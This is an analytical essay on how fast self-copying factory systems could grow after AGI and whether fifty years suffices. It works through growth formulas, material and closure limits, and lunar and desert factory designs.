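# How fast self-copying factories could grow after AGI, and whether fifty years is enough to make them possible

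## What the fifty-year claim says and what would make it true

A self-copying manufacturing base is a set of machines that can build another such set without human labour, from mining and refining the raw materials to making and assembling the parts. Nobody has built one. Even the most automated factories get their machines, chips and metal from other firms, and people still repair and supply the equipment. The fifty-year claim is that such a base becomes possible within about fifty years of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work humans do. The fifty years start when AGI arrives, so when that will happen is a separate question.

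A small version might consist of a mine, a smelter, a machine shop, a chip plant, a power plant, and robots to run them. Excavators dig ore, and the smelter turns it into metal. The machine shop cuts the metal into parts for excavators, furnaces, robots and its own lathes. Chips have the most demanding supply chain. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes robots that mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and construct buildings and power sources for the chips. Machinery wears out, so the robots also spend part of their time on repairs. The base has copied itself when a second set of these facilities and robots is running and can start building a third.

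Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note it labels rough, treats self-copying as a property of a whole set of factories, not of any single robot. Machines in these factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

### Seed, closure and the starting date

The seed is the set of machines from which copying starts. People may build it, because the condition about human labour applies only to what the seed makes.

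Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that the system supplies itself. Even a system with high closure can be limited by outside suppliers. Suppose each base weighs 1,000 tonnes and makes 98 per cent of that weight itself, with the other 20 tonnes being chips and precision bearings. Ten doublings turn one base into 1,024, which requires more than 20,000 tonnes of chips and bearings from outside. If suppliers cannot double their output as fast as the bases double, the supply of these parts will limit how fast the bases multiply. *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine*, which proposes an automated machine shop, says that the smallest technological system that can fully reproduce itself is the size of the entire economy. The proposed machine shop is smaller because it takes inputs from the economy around it.

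Full automation means that robots and AI do every physical and cognitive task that production needs. This excludes much present-day work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that whether machines can replace lawyers or babysitters doesn't affect how fast factories can multiply. Doubling time is how long the stock of productive machinery takes to double. Forethought counts robots and other physical actuators, while Binder counts physical output, but in steady growth both measures have the same doubling time.

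"AGI" is the least settled of these terms, and its definition determines when the fifty years begin. OpenAI's version, which Cotra quotes, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Binder asks for AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. His earlier and more technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, uses the word loosely for AI that can substitute for human labour across the economy, which comes close to full automation. If AGI means that, capable robots exist in year zero and the claim is easier to meet, whereas under the cognitive definition everything physical still has to be built. The claim would be nearly true by definition if AGI meant Cotra's own milestone, a population of AI systems, with the industry behind it, that could go on copying itself if every human died. She notes that Vitalik Buterin has proposed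 something similar as a working definition of AGI.

The fifty-year claim is different from the journalist Timothy B. Lee's median estimate of fifty years for self-sufficient AI, which he gives in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra. Lee counts from the day of the debate, so his fifty years include the wait for AGI.

### Where the idea comes from

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce itself without logical paradox. His automaton had a description of itself, a constructor that could build whatever a description specified, a device for copying descriptions, and a controller. The constructor followed the description to build a second body, then the copier duplicated the description and the controller placed the duplicate in the new body. In the physical version of his scheme, the machine took finished components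 from a store around it, so von Neumann did not address the industrial problem of making them.

*The Autofac Era* takes its name from a 1955 Philip K. Dick story in which self-replicating factories overrun the world and endlessly deliver consumer goods. Engineers later applied the idea to space. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recounts how Armstrong and Sandberg started from a 1980s design for a replicating probe and argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Economists approached the subject through growth theory, and their estimates for a fully automated economy go back at least to Hanson's in 2001. Forethought adopted the name "industrial explosion" for the feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Binder's work on the same loop uses a different result of von Neumann's,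 a method for computing how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

### Why AGI is not enough

Once developers have trained an AI system, they can run millions of copies in parallel. Forethought expects that manufacturers would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even after someone perfects the design, and a complex factory takes longer to build from scratch than an AI system takes to train. When AGI arrives, the supply of skilled mental labor would therefore jump, while the number of excavators and other machines would at first stay the same. Forethought also estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, the efficiency of AI algorithms every year or less, and robot technology every one to four years.

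Those minds would at first act through human workers. Forethought describes a first stage in which workers wear phones or other sensors and AI advises them in real time, redesigns whole production lines and coordinates large projects. It roughly guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, a figure it gets by multiplying gains from better workers, better-run firms and office staff who move into manual jobs. Most of that guess comes from comparing average workers and firms with the best ones, and it is far from clear that AI advice can close the gap. But even a much smaller gain would help people build the seed, which the definition of a self-copying base allows them to do.

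### Three meanings of "possible"

The claim can mean at least three things, and decades may separate them.

- (a) Buildable: the technology exists, so that somebody with enough money and the will to do it could construct a base that copies itself.
- (b) First copy: some base has actually produced a working copy of itself without human labour.
- (c) Material limit: the copying has gone on until raw materials run short.

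A sound engineering design is evidence that a base can be built. This kind of work is called exploratory engineering, and Epoch AI defends it with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI concedes that it picked examples that turned out well. A gap as long as Tsiolkovsky's would use up most of the fifty years, though it might be much shorter in a world with AGI. There is also little exploratory engineering to draw on. Epoch AI could think of only one public example that makes explicit assumptions about what AI can do, a study by Binder of solar power after AGI.

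Whether a buildable base leads to a first copy depends on what people choose to build. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines a world where AI could run every stage of its own production but humans still build and maintain the power stations. She doubts this would last, because chipmakers and AI companies would race to automate. Lee sees less reason to automate every task. For most tasks, he says, a simple robot can already do 90 per cent of the work if a person sets the box of parts beside it, and a mine in Chile needs somebody at that particular mine for the 1 per cent a machine cannot handle. His point applies more strongly to a first copy than to growth in general, because firms seeking profit replace expensive labour, and the last few workers in a vast automated plant may cost very little compared with replacing them.

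Very fast growth might happen without a fully independent base anywhere. Binder calculates that if humans must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could staff a twentyfold expansion before labour ran short. Such an economy would transform the world but still fail the test for a first copy. Cotra expects a murky period like this, with robots everywhere and a few people doing odd jobs whose importance nobody can judge. A strict test would have to last more than one generation, because a seed that starts with a warehouse of chips can equip its first copy from stock. To pass, the copies would have to make copies of their own, including the lithography machines.

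Reaching the material limit would require still more. Cotra argues that to grow by orders of magnitude, an AI civilisation would have to keep finding new sources of energy and raw material, cope with its own heat and pollution, and discover new science. Binder's claim that explosive growth needs no new science is about the early doublings with existing methods, so he and Cotra disagree less than they appear to. He expects the assumption of frozen technology to fail after a few doublings. He also expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. The economy would then move to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants and grow more slowly. An oil shortage of that kind should not count as the material limit, which comes when no affordable substitute remains.

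Evidence for one meaning of the fifty-year claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. Binder's headline result, that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, is about the speed of copying once full automation exists. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. A short doubling time makes the material limit easier to reach after a first copy, but it doesn't show that there will be a first copy.

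### The chain of intervals

The time from AGI to the material limit can be divided into three periods: T₁, from AGI to capable robots; T₂, from capable robots to the first closed production loop; and T₃, from that loop to the material limit. If the periods follow one another, the first-copy version of the claim is true when T₁ + T₂ is at most fifty years, and the material-limit version is true when T₁ + T₂ + T₃ is at most fifty years. A buildable base takes T₁ plus the time needed to design the loop, but not to build it.

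The length of T₁ depends on whether today's robots are limited more by their intelligence or their hardware. Binder thinks AGI would bring capable robots almost automatically, because an AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and so could run machinery if someone gave it actuators. Human operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Cotra leans towards intelligence as the bottleneck. Lee points to the touch sensors and fine control of the human hand, and to wear, because a robot whose elbow motor grinds down after a week will never earn back its cost. The split hook is a good answer to the worry about dexterity, since it shows how much a competent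 mind can do with a crude gripper. But the person using the hook has a body that repairs itself for decades, so the example doesn't address wear.

T₂ starts with one working robot and ends with an industry that needs no human workers. There are two obvious routes. One begins with a compact machine shop that copies as much of itself as it can and buys the rest. The other, raised in the comments on *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine*, puts humanoid robots into existing factories and gradually replaces the workers who build the robots. On both routes, the feedback from machines building machines comes late. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* mostly leaves out robots building robots, on the grounds that the effect begins only once there are many capable robots.

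Lee allows ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to between a hundred million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. He bases this on roll-outs run by people, such as that of sidewalk delivery robots, which looked ready to him six years before the debate but still were not everywhere. In Binder's model, production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI, but the model assumes the robots' research and development is already done, so it starts at the end of T₁. Cotra thinks millions of bodies could sustain an AI civilisation of reasonable size. If she is right, the loop could close well before Lee's twenty years are up, even at a pace he would accept.

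The loop needs enough robots, but every process in it also has to work without the people who now understand it. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on workers' unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. Her first reply is strongest for chips, where there is the most money to be made, and weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the chain. For those suppliers, she relies on general-purpose robots that can learn a new task.

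The stretches can overlap, so adding them together may overstate the total time. Robotics might mature before AGI does, and firms could automate mines and power stations while designers are still improving robot hands. Cotra expects much of the AI supply chain to rely on earlier AI systems by the time AI gains the last skill it lacks. She also takes seriously a route that skips humanoid robots, in which superintelligent systems develop tiny self-replicating machines that borrow from biology.

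T₃ is the number of doublings between the seed and the limit, multiplied by the doubling time. Suppose T₁ and T₂ take 35 years in total, which leaves fifteen years for growth. If the doubling time is one year, the base doubles fifteen times and grows almost 33,000-fold. If it is five years, the base doubles three times and grows eightfold. So at the faster pace, the outcome depends mostly on how soon the loop closes. At the slower pace, the base would need the whole fifty years to grow a thousandfold, even if the loop closed on the first day of AGI.

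## How growth runs on a finite stock of raw material

The last period in the chain, T₃, runs from the first closed production loop to the material limit. In the simplest case machines never wear out and every machine helps to build more. If the seed weighs M₀ tonnes and the stock doubles every T years, its mass after t years is

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

A 100-tonne seed that doubles yearly weighs about 100,000 tonnes after ten years and about 100 million tonnes after twenty. Now suppose that the material within reach is enough for R tonnes of machines. Setting M(t) equal to R and solving for t gives the time at which the base has used it all:

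t = T × log₂(R/M₀)

The ratio R/M₀ is the material headroom, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings the material allows. A headroom of 1,000 allows about ten doublings, and a headroom of a million allows about twenty. Ten times as much material adds only 3.3 doublings, however large the base already is. A tenfold error in R therefore moves the date when the material runs out by 3.3 years if the base doubles every year, and by 17 years if it doubles every five years. An error in the doubling time T moves the date further, because T multiplies the whole expression. The 100-tonne seed takes twenty years to reach 100 million tonnes if it doubles every year, and forty if it doubles every two years.

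Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, makes the same point with bacteria that divide every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At 11:59 the bottle is half full. If the bacteria then find three more empty bottles, they have four times the space, which lasts until 12:02.

The doubling time can differ from the time a factory takes to build its copy. If a copy starts work only when it is complete, the stock doubles once per copying cycle. Freitas and Merkle (2004) show in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the stock grows faster if finished parts of the copy start work sooner. With the cycle split in two, the first half of the copy helps during the second half, and one factory becomes 2.25 by the end of the cycle. With four stages it becomes 2.44, and with ever finer stages the figure approaches e, about 2.72, so the stock doubles in 0.69 of a cycle. If each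 copy instead needs a full cycle of commissioning before it can build anything, the number of factories follows the Fibonacci sequence and doubles only every 1.44 cycles. After twenty cycles, one factory becomes roughly half a billion if parts start work as soon as they are finished, a million if copies start work when complete, and under twenty thousand if each copy needs a cycle of commissioning.

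Freitas and Zachary (1981), who designed a lunar factory that grows from a 100-ton seed, used the fastest of these rules for their most striking numbers. They assumed that the seed would take a year to set up and could then make 100 tons of its own components a year. They calculated that if machines work together and each new subsystem is used as soon as it is built, output reaches about a million tons a year after ten years and more than 4 billion after eighteen. Yearly doubling from the same seed gives about 51,000 tons and 13 million tons. The fast rule requires each new subsystem to be useful before the rest of its factory is finished, which is plausible for a lathe but not for a furnace that still has no power supply.

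### The logistic curve

Exponential growth that runs at full speed until the last tonne and then stops dead is an odd picture of scarcity. The usual alternative is the logistic equation, which ecologists use for populations that fill their habitat:

dM/dt = gM(1 − M/K)

Here g is the growth rate with no shortage, equal to 0.693/T, and K is the largest stock the material can support. As M approaches K, the term in brackets shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The table below uses a K of 1,000 times the starting stock and a g of 0.59 a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives this rate for a fully automated economy, after allowing for higher mining costs and construction delays.

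| Share of the limit reached | Exponential growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 years | 8.0 years |
| 50% | 10.5 years | 11.7 years |
| 90% | 11.5 years | 15.4 years |
| 99% | 11.7 years | 19.5 years |

Logistic growth reaches half its limit one doubling time later than exponential growth would, as long as the limit is far above the starting size. Most of the delay comes after that point.

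In the equation, scarcity slows growth in exact proportion to the share of the limit already used, starting with the first tonne, but real deposits need not follow this pattern. If the first half of a metal costs about as much per tonne to dig as the first tenth, growth stays exponential for longer and then slows more sharply. If good ore is only a small part of the total, growth slows early. The limit, K, can also rise, because a new process can turn ordinary rock into ore.

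The logistic curve also levels off and stays level, which suits materials that remain in the machines. Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, while most oil has gone up in smoke. For a fuel, what counts is the total burned so far. Bartlett adds up a consumption rate that starts at r₀ and grows at rate g, and finds that a stock R lasts

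(1/g) × ln(gR/r₀ + 1) years.

A fuel that would last 100 years at today's rate of use lasts about seven if use grows at 0.59 a year, and a thousand-year supply lasts about eleven. Again, a tenfold larger supply allows about 3.3 more doublings. But when the fuel runs out, the base shrinks instead of levelling off, unless it already has another source of power.

Two commenters in an online forum disagreed about which growth curve AGI-run factories would follow. One argued that many things that look exponential slow down after a few doublings, and that it is very hard to know which curve applies until growth is about to slow. The other imagined solar panels across the deserts, mines deeper than today's, and later factories spreading over the Moon. This commenter said growth would be basically exponential if the penalty were only 10 per cent by the time factories covered half the Moon.

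The logistic equation slows growth more than that, by 50 per cent at the halfway mark, but the delay up to that point is still only one doubling time. Up to a tenth of the limit, the delay is about two months at g = 0.59. So if K is far above any size that matters to people, the second commenter is right that the choice of curve hardly matters. The first commenter is right about what anyone could observe, because at 1 per cent of the limit logistic growth runs at 0.584 a year instead of 0.590, and no real production statistics are good enough to show the difference. Early growth is therefore almost useless for estimating K. K can't be worked out from the formulas either, and if land or pollution limits growth before ore does, that limit may be only a few doublings away.

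The first commenter had a better objection, that only so much building can go on in parallel. Because of this limit, growth can stop being exponential while most of the material is still in the ground.

### Fixed flows and moving frontiers

Freitas and Merkle list four conditions for continuous exponential growth. The machines need abundant material, energy and information; their waste must not get in their way; geometry must not restrict where they can stand or move; and they must survive long enough to copy themselves. If any condition fails, growth may stop or become polynomial, following a fixed power of time.

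A fixed yearly supply violates the first condition. Suppose that the 100-tonne seed doubles yearly, but mines outside its control deliver at most a million tonnes of material a year. This supply starts to limit growth after about fourteen years, when the base weighs 1.4 million tonnes. From then on, the base adds a million tonnes a year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. After twenty years it weighs about 7.6 million tonnes, instead of the 100 million that yearly doubling would have produced. Reaching 100 million tonnes would take more than a century, even though the ore exists.

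A base that builds its own mines escapes this limit, since the flow of raw material grows along with everything else. The flow could realistically be fixed if a government issued a set number of mining permits, or if the base needed a metal such as cobalt, which comes almost entirely as a by-product of copper and nickel. Output is also capped if the surroundings can absorb only so much heat or slag each year.

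Geometry limits growth when new machines can go up only at the edge of the area already built. If the edge moves outward at v kilometres a year, the area after t years is πv²t², so doubling the time quadruples the area. A base that doubles its area every year needs its edge to keep speeding up. If the edge can move at most 10 kilometres a year, the base can no longer double yearly once its radius reaches about 29 kilometres. Freitas and Merkle describe a calculation by Taneja and Walsh for identical square factories packed side by side. After four generations, the inner factories have neighbours on every side and can't build more copies. Under one layout rule, the total after n generations is 2n² − 6n + 8. This gives 16 factories after four generations, the same as doubling, but only 148 after ten, when doubling would give 1,024, and 688 after twenty, when doubling would give more than a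 million.

Freitas and Zachary reply that the interior of a real factory need not run out of material, because the factory can keep corridors open to carry material in and products out. It can also ship seeds to distant sites, where each grows its own patch until the patches meet. On Earth, where trucks and ships cross continents in days, I expect the speed of the frontier to depend on how fast roads, power lines and land rights spread, not on how fast machines can travel.

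### Imported parts

When closure is incomplete, growth also depends on outside suppliers. If closure by mass is c, each tonne of new machinery needs 1 − c tonnes from outside. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) describes a lunar factory with 80 per cent closure, which needs Earth to send 20 per cent of the mass of every new copy.

If suppliers can send only I tonnes a year, the base can add at most I/(1 − c) tonnes of machinery a year, where c is the closure. That is 25 tonnes for each imported tonne at 96 per cent closure and 100 tonnes at 99 per cent. Growth becomes linear once it reaches this limit. Higher closure raises the limit, which delays linear growth and makes it faster, but does not prevent it. With imports of 1,000 tonnes a year, the 100-tonne seed that doubles yearly stops growing exponentially after 8.5 years at 96 per cent closure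 and after 10.5 years at 99 per cent.

To keep growing exponentially on constant imports, the base has to halve the share it can't make itself each time it doubles in size. Starting from 4 per cent, ten doublings would bring that share down to 0.004 per cent. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a lunar industry planned along these lines. Earth first sends whole machines, then boxes of electronics, then only chips, and finally nothing. In the paper's rough model, 12 tonnes landed over about twenty years grow into 156 tonnes of equipment. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes landed, the total can reach 40,000 tonnes, which is eight more doublings from about three and a half times the imports. This depends on the lunar industry making its own chips before demand for them surges.

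Chips are usually the last parts a growing base starts to make for itself, because the equipment that makes them is so much heavier than the chips. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1 for a machine of several tons that makes a few ounces of chips. That equipment would be too heavy for a small seed to include but would add very little to the mass of a million-tonne base. Closure is therefore likely to rise in jumps as the base grows large enough to support each new plant.

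Each new plant also has parts of its own, which have to be made too. Freitas and Zachary show that the list of parts is finite only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind of part. With an average of 0.5, an initial list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000, and with 0.9 it grows to 10,000. The base must also make every part fast enough, because the slowest essential part to make limits how fast the rest can be used.

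### Poorer ores, worn machines and recycling

As miners move to poorer deposits, they need more equipment for each tonne of metal, and T lengthens. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests this by raising the capital that all mining needs, including oil and gas extraction. The growth rate starts at 0.79 a year and falls to 0.70 when mining needs twice the capital, 0.50 at five times, 0.32 at ten times and 0.17 at twenty times. The doubling time rises from about 0.9 years to 4.2. Oil and gas cause most of the fall in growth. A twentyfold increase for copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines alone lowers the rate only to 0.75, because those mines are a small part of the machinery that the economy has to reproduce.

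When T lengthens with each doubling, the size of R affects the timing more than the logarithm suggests. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent longer than the last, ten doublings take 26 years instead of ten, and a tenfold larger R adds another 26 years instead of 3.3. Binder estimates a much smaller slowdown for metals, with poorer ores taking about 0.02 off the yearly growth rate over the first several doublings. He thinks even that is too high because manufacturers could switch to cheaper materials.

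Wear directly lowers the net growth rate, which Freitas and Merkle write as the birth rate of machines minus their death rate. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, a base that builds at 70 per cent a year grows at 60 per cent, and its doubling time rises only from 1.0 to 1.2 years. A base that builds at 14 per cent grows at 4 per cent, and its doubling time rises from five years to seventeen. Wear also limits the size of a base with a fixed supply of material. A base that receives a million tonnes a year and scraps a tenth of its stock each year without recycling it stops growing at 10 million tonnes.

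Recycling does surprisingly little for a base that is growing fast. Grosse (2010), in *Is recycling "part of the solution"?*, shows that when the use of a material grows at a steady rate, recycling postpones depletion by a fixed interval and does not slow it. If machines last L years and recyclers recover a share r of the scrap, the delay in years is

−(1/g) × ln(1 − r × e^(−gL))

Recovering 80 per cent of the material in scrapped machines makes a supply last five times as long if use is constant, but growth reduces the gain. With seven-year machine lives and 3 per cent growth, a supply that would have lasted 100 years lasts 135. At g = 0.59, the same recycling adds only about eight days, because the machines being scrapped were built when the base was a sixtieth of its present size. If a tenth of the machines instead fail at random each year, there is more scrap to recover because some fail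 young, but even perfect recycling adds only about three months.

Once growth stops, how long the base can last depends on recycling. Pirard calculates that a process that recovers 95 per cent of a metal each cycle will have lost half of it after fourteen cycles. If machines last seven years, fourteen cycles take about a century.

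## Engineering designs for self-copying factories

Most of the detailed designs for self-copying factories are for the Moon, where launch costs give engineers a strong reason to make parts on site. The best known came from a 1980 summer study sponsored by NASA at the University of Santa Clara in California. Eighteen educators and fifteen NASA engineers considered how space missions might use automation over the next 25 to 50 years (Freitas 1981, *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study On Advanced Automation*). One of their teams designed the lunar factory.

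### NASA's lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a factory that grows from a 100-tonne seed, roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. After landing, the seed's robots unpack it into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots, modified from front loaders, level the ground, and paving robots melt the soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight. The mining robots also dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc and carry soil to the factory's hoppers. A chemical plant sorts the mineral grains in an electric field and dissolves them in hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and silicon. Furnaces cast parts from iron, aluminium and basalt, and lasers finish the parts that must fit closely. Assembly robots join the parts, and mobile robots install the new machines at the edge of the disc, under a roof of solar cells that spreads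 as the factory grows.

| Subsystem | Estimated mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Parts fabrication, without electronics | 0.1–20.4 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Warehouse and transport vehicles | 2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 |
| Total | 63–146 |

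The total leaves out the electronics plant, which the team put at 3 tonnes in one place and 7 in another. The estimates for parts fabrication differ by a factor of about 150, and those for the seed's power supply range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because earlier studies had arrived at similar figures and NASA's administrator had been using the number in public. It also chose that size because the smallest acid plant that works like a large one weighs about a tonne, so a much smaller seed would need a different design.

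The team also assumed a replication time of one year and sized the machines to meet it. A copy needs about 4,000 tonnes of soil. If the mining robots drive 40 kilometres per round trip at 10 kilometres an hour and spend half their time on other work and repairs, each trip takes eight hours. To collect the soil in a year, they must bring back 3.7 tonnes between them on each trip, which takes two robots of 2.2 tonnes each. This shows that the plan is consistent, but not that the factory would copy itself in a year.

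Each working year in the team's growth table takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory can't run during the two-week lunar night. The million tons a year that Freitas and Zachary reach after ten working years would therefore take twenty calendar years, and their 4 billion tons would take 36.

Freitas and Merkle point out that the team aimed for 100 per cent closure in materials, parts and energy, including its own chips, while earlier studies had settled for 90 to 96 per cent. Information was the exception, since people on Earth might still supervise the factory. The case for closure is strongest for materials. The team listed 18 chemical elements that the factory needs and checked whether lunar soil holds enough of each. Hydrogen had the smallest margin. The soil for one copy yields about 200 kilograms of it, and the acids, water and other chemicals use 95 per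 cent of that. Only 5 per cent is left to cover leaks, so one large leak could stop the factory from copying itself.

The team had no such calculation for parts. One would have required listing every screw, spring and washer in the seed and showing that the factory could make each in time, which the team thought would take tens of thousands of hours. It argued instead that machines everywhere consist of the same few kinds of part, such as bolts, shafts, gaskets and pipes, and that the factory could make each kind.

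The computers look easier now than they did in 1980. The team estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Writing the control software was harder. The mining robots had to interpret shadows, judge risks and dig as a skilled bulldozer driver would, and the team admitted that some of this was beyond the technology of the time. One expert the team relied on doubted that a front loader could ever dig automatically. AGI would supply most of the missing judgement, so the design is more credible for a world with AGI than it was for the 1980s.

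### Solar panels from desert soil

In *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems* (1995), Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt moved the idea to a desert on Earth. Their machines, called auxons, would turn dirt, air and sunlight into solar panels and more auxons. Discover's *robot build thyself* describes how they might work at White Sands in New Mexico, with panels stretching for hundreds of miles. Digger auxons would scrape up an inch of soil, and transport auxons would take it to electric ovens. Production auxons would shape the resulting metal and silicon into parts and panels, which assembly auxons would fit into place.

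Freitas and Merkle describe robots 10 to 30 centimetres long that run on a grid of electrified ceramic track. Eight-metre-long kilns among the tracks bake new sections. The design has about a thousand robots per hectare. They give no weight for a seed. The colony would double every three to six months, so one hectare would grow to 10,000 square kilometres in five to ten years.

The colony needs only the ten most common elements in desert topsoil, which the ovens separate by heating the soil with carbon to as much as 2,300°C. Since those elements make up most of the soil, the diggers process little more material than ends up in the machines. NASA's factory, by comparison, processes 40 tonnes of soil for every tonne of machinery. Digging less also reduces the energy needed for each copy, which helps explain the short doubling time.

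Lackner and Wendt showed that the ten elements are enough to make the chemicals that the ovens use. According to Freitas and Merkle, they did not show the same for the auxons, crucibles, heat sensors or chip plant. Lackner and Wendt also conceded that hydrogen could easily leak at 1,800°C and explode in the Earth's atmosphere. Other designers rejected this high-temperature method in favour of acid. Lackner and Wendt's doubling time is four to eight times shorter in calendar terms than that of NASA's factory, but the estimate deserves less weight because nobody has added up the machinery that has to double.

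### A small seed with help from Earth

Metzger's team planned a seed that could not copy itself at first. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) gives a mass of 7.7 tons for the seed in what appears to be an earlier version of this plan. That seed consists of excavators, chemical plants, refineries and equipment for making solar cells. The excavators in the team's later paper weigh 0.35 tonnes, compared with 4.4 tonnes for the mining robots in the NASA seed. The team based the 0.35-tonne figure on machines that they and others had built and field-tested.

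In the plan by Metzger and colleagues, the first machines on the Moon use crude alloys and ceramics to build a less advanced second generation, which the plan compares to machines of the 1700s. Later generations gradually return to modern industry. Plastics and rubber come next, made from carbon and hydrogen in the ice at the lunar poles. This ice also eases the hydrogen shortage that worried the NASA team, which did not know the ice was there. The fourth generation builds lithography machines, and the fifth makes the chips. Closure rises with each generation and is complete in the sixth.

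Metzger and colleagues' plan has no fixed replication time, because no generation is a copy of the one before. They avoid the word "self-replicator" and expect a network of specialised sites, with perhaps one chip laboratory supplying the whole Moon. Six generations in about twenty years leaves little more than three years for each, and most generations would have to get new kinds of plant working in that time. People on Earth operate the early machines remotely, and the robots take over as their software improves.

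The paper gives rough figures for mass and time but doesn't estimate the cost of developing the technology or operating it from Earth. It also assumes that, after another couple of decades of improvement in robot hands and vision, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. That assumption matters more than any of the mass figures. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* estimates that developing the hardware and maintaining a crewed lunar outpost alongside it would take less than 30 per cent of the civil space spending of the International Space Station's partner countries, with most of that going to the outpost.

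### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

The NASA team measured the difficulty of closure by how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory has to process for each kilogram of machinery. It compared three lists of elements: the 84 used in American industry, a shorter list of 28, and the 18 in its own design. With any of these lists, 90 per cent closure takes between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil. Full closure takes 45 kilograms with 18 elements, 1,631 with 28, and 2,984 with 84. The team estimated that a factory using all 84 would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

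Rare elements account for the difference. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper, so at the team's assumed efficiency a kilogram of copper takes about 75 tonnes of soil. A kilogram of tungsten, which toolmakers use in hard cutting bits, takes about 3,000 tonnes. The team avoided most of these elements by changing the design. For instance, its factory uses aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt. The problem is much smaller on Earth, where geological processes have concentrated copper and tungsten into ores hundreds of times richer than lunar soil.

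A factory that relies on inferior substitutes for parts it can't make may have high closure and still copy itself slowly. One engineer who planned a small self-copying machine shop proposed cutting steel with hardened steel bits, which the shop could resharpen itself, instead of buying carbide ones. A critic replied that the best tool steels also contain uncommon metals, and that industry uses carbide because it works better. The engineer accepted some loss of efficiency because he expected simpler machines to copy themselves sooner, but only a working shop could show whether he or the critic is right.

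Bearings use ordinary steel, but they are hard to make because the balls must be almost perfectly round and the machines that grind them also run on precision bearings. A worn grinder makes worse bearings, which then make the next grinder less accurate. Toolmakers worked out between about 1750 and 1840 how to make accurate tools with less accurate ones, so these errors need not build up. But each generation of factories has to repeat that work, or the factories will gradually lose the ability to copy themselves. Lubricants are easy to make on Earth, where oil and plants supply the carbon and hydrogen, but both elements are scarce in ordinary lunar soil, and most oils evaporate in a vacuum.

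Making chips requires very pure materials, fine precision and very heavy equipment. The NASA team allowed 7 tonnes for a whole chip plant. Today a single machine for printing the finest chip patterns weighs more than 100 tonnes, more than the entire seed. A lunar factory could use older, simpler chips, which need lighter equipment, but its robots would then have less computing power on board. Using AGI to run the factory makes this problem worse, because the AGI needs advanced chips somewhere, even if they are in a data centre on Earth.

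Designers call a factory's imported parts "vitamins". The National Space Society describes a space manufacturing plant that makes solar power satellites from about 90 per cent lunar material. The rest comes from Earth because the Moon lacks the material or the component is too difficult to make in space. In the 2023 asteroid design, robots build thousands of frames from local rock, then fit them with electronics and actuators they brought with them.

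Whether to ship parts or make them depends on how many copies the factory will produce. If each copy needs 10 kilograms of chips, a 7-tonne chip plant saves launch weight only after 700 copies, and a 10,000-tonne plant with modern equipment only after a million. A population that doubles each cycle passes 700 copies after about ten doublings and a million after about twenty, so the heavier plant starts saving weight only about ten doublings after the lighter one. Shipping is better at the start, but imports that don't grow will eventually limit the factory's growth, as the formula for incomplete closure showed.

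Shipping is cheap on Earth, so a factory could buy its "vitamins", the parts it cannot make itself, for as long as other firms sell them. But it would fail the test for a first copy if people still made those parts.

### Taking Mercury apart

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg took the idea furthest in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). They combined the replicating probe with a procedure for taking planets apart, as Epoch AI recounts. They proposed turning Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors, which would power the launch of probes to other galaxies. Freitas's 1980 probe design had a seed of 433 tons, but a version that used all 84 industrial elements would have taken 500 years to copy itself. The Mercury scheme would be faster because of its solar collectors.

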